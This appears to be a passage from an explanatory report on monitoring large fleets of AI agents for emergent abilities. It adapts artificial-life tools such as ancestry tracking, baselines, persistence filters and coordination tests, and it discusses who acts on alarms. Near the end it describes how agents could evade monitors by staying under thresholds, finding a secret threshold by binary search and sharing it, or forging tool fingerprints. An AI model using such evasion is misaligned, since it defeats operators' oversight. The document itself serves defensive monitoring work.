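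| Part of the monitor | Published work | Untested extension |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Complete ancestry logs for digital organisms | Logging what each agent had read before it made a tool |
| Components | Genes or genotypes, counted while in use | Tools, functions and groups of agents |
| Baseline | Shadow runs, unreadable artifacts, sham actions | A control group inside a working fleet |
| Population measure | Evolutionary activity and persistence filters | A filter that sends surviving tools to a direct test |
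| Direct test | Running single programs outside their population | Restored agents with and without a tool, alone and in groups |
| Response | Proposals for automatic circuit breakers | A default action when nobody answers an alarm |

### What to record

In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues logged every action, line of dialogue, memory write, vote, proposal and tool call. A fleet operator would need the same log. For each tool or note, the operator would also need to know which agent made it, which version it came from, what that agent had read in that session, and which agents used it afterwards.

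The reading list matters because an agent can take an idea from another agent's note and write its own script without copying any text. But agents ignore much of what they read, so the list shows only possible sources. To find the real one, the operator could restore the agent and rerun the session with each item removed in turn. Twelve items with ten reruns each would take 120 sessions, so this is practical only for tools that have already triggered an alarm.

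When several agents share a task, the information needed to reconstruct what they did is spread across their separate contexts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, warns that there may be no single complete record. It recommends logging both what each agent received in a message and what it inferred from it, and marking which shared artifacts somebody has verified.

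*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes an append-only ledger with cryptographically linked entries, which would expose any tampering with the record. The paper also proposes giving every agent, including those created by other agents, a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. Such detailed records create a privacy problem, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) calls for monitoring methods that protect privacy, such as computing on encrypted data.

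### Following copies without a central record

A company that runs all its agents on its own servers can log each copy directly. *A Guide to Tracking Phylogenies in Parallel and Distributed Agent-based Evolution Models* (Moreno, Ranjan and colleagues, 2024) recommends direct tracking wherever one central process can keep the record, because the result is exact. Direct tracking becomes difficult when copies spread across thousands of processors, and would also be difficult for tools that pass between companies.

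Their alternative, hereditary stratigraphy, stores the record in the copies themselves. Each digital organism carries a series of random values, called fingerprints, that have no effect on what it does. Its offspring inherits the series and adds one new random value. Suppose the fingerprints are single digits and three tools carry these series:

| Tool | Fingerprints, oldest first |
|---|---|
| A | 4 7 1 9 3 |
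| B | 4 7 1 2 8 |
| C | 4 0 6 6 5 |

A and B first differ at the fourth value, so their lineages must have separated by then. C had separated from both by the second value, which makes A and B the closest relatives. Matches are weaker evidence than mismatches, because two separate lineages draw the same digit one time in ten.

In practice, a fingerprint is usually a single bit, which matches by chance half the time, or a byte, which matches by chance once in 256 times. Single bits take less space, so an organism can carry more of them. In tests with 256 bits per organism, Moreno and colleagues found that single bits generally gave more informative family trees, while bytes produced almost no false groupings. An operator who must prove that two harmful tools share an origin would want bytes or larger fingerprints.

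To save space, organisms discard some old fingerprints. One method keeps a larger share of recent fingerprints than of old ones. With 256 one-bit fingerprints, it dates a split to within about 13% of how long ago it happened, so the estimate for a split 100 copies ago could be off by about 13 copies. With a 64-bit generation counter, the whole record takes 40 bytes. The method also works at very large scale. *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution* reports rebuilding the ancestry of a billion sampled genomes in under three hours, from simulations with 954 trillion replications.

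Applying the method to agents' tools would require the software that copies files to add a fingerprint to every copy. An agent could delete or forge a tool's series of fingerprints, though a cryptographic signature on each new fingerprint would expose a forgery. A tool that combines two others would inherit two series. Moreno and colleagues say the method can be extended to organisms with two parents, but they tested it only on single-parent descent. A tool that an agent rebuilt from a description would not carry the original's fingerprints, so the reading list would still be necessary.

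### What to count

*TerraLingua* points out that when weights are frozen, growth has to come from the shared environment. Tools and notes are therefore the obvious components to count. Counting only files would treat every rewrite as a new component, so a second count should group tools by function, treating two scripts as one component if they give the same outputs on the same test inputs. As in Geb, a component should count only while agents use it.

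The monitor needs to count groups of agents separately from individual agents. The operator could link two agents whenever one uses something the other made, then look for clusters that last for weeks. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar search for "intelligence cores", stable groups with heavy traffic between their members. They note that agents may be deleted, restarted or copied, or may create sub-agents, so the monitor would have to track lineages of agents instead of running processes. Hammond and colleagues would also measure how often agents deal with one another instead of with people, and how central each agent is to the network. They warn that a gradual change in connections can cause a sudden change in the whole network's behavior.

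### Baselines for agents that have work to do

A full shadow run would disrupt a working fleet, so an operator could instead block one route of influence at a time.

| Baseline | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents | All influence from other agents | Agents also lose ordinary help, so their work changes |
| Unreadable artifacts | Influence through shared files | Agents have less to read, which may help them |
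| Irrelevant artifacts of the same length | Useful content, but not the burden of reading | Agents may notice and stop reading |
| Shuffled messages | The match between a message and its situation | Misdirected messages can cause real errors |
| Chance choice among equivalent tools | Merit as a reason for a tool to spread | It works only where several tools do the same job |

Running agents in isolation shows how often they invent the same thing independently. If forty isolated agents with the same model produce the payment script as often as forty connected ones, its spread is not evidence that the connected agents influenced each other. The closest published examples of a control with unreadable artifacts are TerraLingua's inert condition and the sham control that Sharma used in Genesis. An office agent might discover the sham when it tried to reread its own note, so the operator could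 let each agent read its own files but not other agents' files.

Choosing scripts at random comes closest to a true shadow run. When four scripts pass the same checks, the shared folder could give an agent one of them at random, with each script's probability proportional to its current number of users. Scripts would then spread as they do under drift, while the agents kept working normally.

Isolation, blocking and shuffling are safer in a control group of restored agents that receive copies of real tasks and have no access to live systems. The control group and the fleet would eventually have little in common, a fault that Channon fixed in the original shadow run. The operator could fix it the same way, by replacing the control group with a fresh copy of the fleet every two weeks. A new underlying model would also require a new baseline, because old survival rates might no longer apply.

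### Testing agents alone and together

Agents must be tested directly to find out whether a tool adds an ability, because population statistics only show which tools last. Testing agents at random can easily miss a rare ability. If 25 agents out of 10,000 have a new ability, a random sample of 200 has only a 39% chance of including any of them, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 1,200. Using the record to find the tools that have lasted, then testing one user of each, takes less testing. A small random sample is still worthwhile, because some abilities may not be stored in any tool.

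Testing in four arrangements would help show where an ability comes from.

| | Fresh agents without the accumulated files | Restored agents with the files |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Success means the model already had the ability | Success only here and below means the files supply it |
| A group | Success only in this row means the ability depends on teamwork | Success only here means it needs both files and teamwork |

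A group also gets more attempts than one agent. If a lone agent succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of ten agents working separately will succeed about 65% of the time. A team of ten that succeeds 60% of the time has therefore shown no benefit from teamwork. The fair comparison is with ten separate agents that have the same total computing time.

A stricter test uses only tasks that every member has repeatedly failed alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a similar analysis of people working with an AI model. The people improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone, so they were not simply adopting its answers. Tomašev and colleagues look for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing populations of models, as well as single models,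 for dangerous abilities.

If a language model grades the tests, it should not be the model the agents run on, because a grader that shares the agents' mistakes would mark them correct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

### An information-based test for coordination

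Agents may also coordinate in ways that no list of tasks covers. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests for this using only records of behaviour. One of his measures compares how well the group as a whole predicts its own next state with how well its members do separately:

score = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

V_t is a measure of the whole group at time t, X_{k,t} is the behaviour of agent k, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 every day. Each agent's choices look random, but the pair alternates daily between matching and differing. Knowing whether they match today then provides one bit about whether they will match tomorrow, while either agent's choice alone provides none. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, and a positive score indicates synergy, which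 is information that only the group as a whole carries.

If ten agents all choose 0 one day and 1 the next, the group's current state still perfectly predicts its next state, but so does each member's, and the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Riedl acknowledges that shared information can make the score negative even when synergy exists. This is a serious problem for a company whose agents are copies of one model.

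Riedl's agents played a guessing game in groups of ten. Each agent guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. Agents didn't know the group's size or each other's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten responded the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target, so they had to take different roles. Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions: plain instructions, a different persona for each agent, and personas with an instruction to think about what the others might do.

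Riedl shuffled the records after the games to find out what chance alone would produce. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. The other shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserved the pattern within each agent's guesses but broke their alignment with the other agents' guesses. An operator could do the same with a fleet's logs without disturbing any agent, but couldn't learn from the shuffled logs how the agents would have responded to different messages.

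Across all 600 groups, the evidence for synergy was very strong (combined p < 10⁻¹⁶). But only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% that a well-calibrated test would flag by chance. The test can therefore detect coordination across many similar groups, but an operator can't use it to decide which group to investigate. Testing every pair in a fleet of 10,000 agents, about 50 million pairs, would produce about 2.5 million false alarms at a 5% false-alarm rate. The operator would instead have to choose groups using records of which agents use each other's work, and pool the results.

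Coordination also differs from ability. Agents told to think about the others behaved in a more stable and aligned way, but success rates were similar across the three conditions. Groups did better only when they had both synergy and shared information. Riedl tested a single game, and his pairwise measure can't detect effects that require three agents. Riedl and Rosas add that a full analysis is intractable for six or more variables, and that the results depend on which parts, target and timescale are chosen.

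### A worked example with 10,000 agents

All the numbers in this example are invented. A fleet of 10,000 agents creates about 2,000 new tools a day that add no ability, and one that does.

The simplest alarm tracks how many new tools agents create each day. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using the rate of tool creation as one trigger for a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that slows or stops activity. If agents created tools independently, a count averaging 2,000 a day would typically vary by about 45, so 2,200 would be very unusual. But agents that share a model and react to the same events create tools in bursts. If the typical variation is 200, the count will reach 2,200 about one day in six. In either case, the alarm could catch a sudden change across the fleet but not a single new ability, because one useful tool among 2,000 would not noticeably change the count.

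A persistence filter, which flags only tools still in use after t days, does better. Suppose the control group shows that a useless tool has a 20% chance of falling out of use each day, and a useful one has a 2% chance. The filter then produces 2,000 × 0.8ᵗ false alarms a day. Suppose also that a useful tool that catches on doubles its users every three days. The direct test, which compares restored agents with and without the tool, passes 1% of useless tools and 90% of useful ones.

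| Days in use before an alarm | False alarms a day, filter only | Useful tools caught, filter only | False alarms a day, with direct test | Useful tools caught, with direct test | Users of a spreading tool by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,024 | 94% | 10 | 85% | 2 |
| 7 | 419 | 87% | 4.2 | 78% | 5 |
| 14 | 88 | 75% | 0.9 | 68% | 25 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 55% | 0.02 | 49% | 1,024 |
| 45 | 0.09 | 40% | Under 0.001 | 36% | All 10,000 |

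With the filter alone, the monitor must wait about 30 days to keep false alarms manageable, and by then a tenth of the fleet may use the tool. Longer waits also miss more of the useful tools, because some fall out of use before the alarm. The direct test removes 99% of false alarms, the same share that about 21 more days of waiting would remove. Adding it makes a 14-day filter practical but requires about 89 tests a day, or about 3,600 daily runs if each test takes 20 attempts with the tool and 20 without.

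The number of available investigators also limits how short the wait can be. If each alarm takes two working days to investigate, the 14-day filter with direct tests keeps about three people busy, and the 7-day filter about ten.

These figures depend heavily on useless tools disappearing at a constant rate. If agents copy tools from one another at random, a tool that has lasted has probably gained users, so it is less likely to disappear. In a simple model with the same 20% loss on the first day, the share of useless tools still in use after t days is 1/(1 + 0.25t). The 30-day filter would then give 235 false alarms a day instead of 2.5, and waiting longer would barely help. The 14-day filter with direct tests would give about 4.4. The operator therefore has to measure how many useless tools survive over the filter's full length instead of extrapolating from the first few days.

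Measuring the false-alarm rate takes a fairly large control group. Five hundred agents would create about 100 tools a day. Of 1,400 tools followed for 14 days, about 62 would survive at the constant rate, enough to estimate the false-alarm rate to within about 25%. Of 3,000 tools followed for 30 days, only about four would survive, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.5 times the estimate.

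Persistence filters miss tools that an agent uses once and deletes. Tools that handle passwords, payments or other agents' permissions should therefore skip the filter and go straight to a direct test. If they make up 2% of new tools, this adds 40 tests and 0.4 false alarms a day, and detection is delayed only by the time the test takes.

The operator can test the whole system by planting harmless tools that add a known ability, then measuring how many the monitor finds and how long it takes. Akkil and colleagues describe a related use of their platform, in which researchers introduce a rogue agent or an outside shock and watch whether its effects spread.

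### How far the comparison with digital organisms holds

Persistence, descent and comparison with a baseline require only components that appear, get used and disappear, as tools in a shared folder do. The components don't have to change by random mutation. Hammond and colleagues argue that selection also acts on AI systems, because developers and users keep some and discard others. They cite an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which successful strategies passed to later generations of agents playing a cooperation game. Populations of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout, while GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined. Inherited strategies can evidently lead populations to develop differently.

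Quantitative results from artificial life are much less likely to transfer. The speed of natural selection limits biological evolution, but Hammond and colleagues point out that software agents face no such limit. A digital organism spreads only by reproducing, whereas one message could give a tool to 10,000 agents overnight. A 14-day filter that seems quick when the number of agents using a tool doubles every three days would then be far too slow.

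A population loses a gene when the last organism carrying it dies, but an agent that stops running a script may still have the method in its notes or be able to write the script again. The number of tools in use can therefore fall while the fleet's abilities stay the same.

Latent abilities would create the most work, because every alarm would require testing fresh agents to rule out an ability the model had all along.

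Agents may also react to being monitored. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions, and therefore recommend changing the triggers and keeping them secret. But the triggers may not stay secret for long. An agent that learns only whether each attempt set off an alarm can find a threshold between 1 and 1,000 in ten attempts by halving the range each time, and can then post it for other agents. Random inspections are harder to evade because an agent that knows the rule still can't tell which tools the operator will inspect.

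Digital organisms have also adapted to tests, but only through selection over many generations, whereas an agent could learn about the monitor from a single note. Unlike TerraLingua's observer, a monitor for a deployed fleet can't be completely invisible, because agents will notice when a tool stops working.

The comparison therefore offers useful methods but is little help in choosing settings, for which operators would have to measure survival rates, false-alarm rates and delays in their own fleets.

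### Who has to act on an alarm

An alarm needs a named person with the authority to act, a deadline, and a default action if nobody responds, as the missed warnings at OpenAI illustrate. For a single suspicious tool, the default could be to block that tool and leave the fleet running. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar range of responses, from limiting the activity of particular agents to pausing everything that isn't essential. They acknowledge that many of their proposals are not yet fully developed in practice.

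*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains how authority over agents depends on who governs them. When one organisation governs all the agents, it can inspect and stop the whole system. When several organisations share a platform under common rules, each controls only its own agents, so the rules need to specify who can pause the platform. On the open internet, no one governs all the agents, and a company can restrict only its own.

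Access to evidence has the same limits. If the payment script and the permission to issue refunds belonged to agents of different companies, each company would see an ordinary agent, and neither would see that the two agents together can move money. Hammond and colleagues warn that measuring such joint abilities may require data that outsiders and even other model providers cannot obtain. Tomašev and colleagues propose that several independent bodies have the power to monitor these markets, investigate incidents and intervene. Those bodies would need access to both companies' records before an alarm, because a baseline has to include the period before the change.
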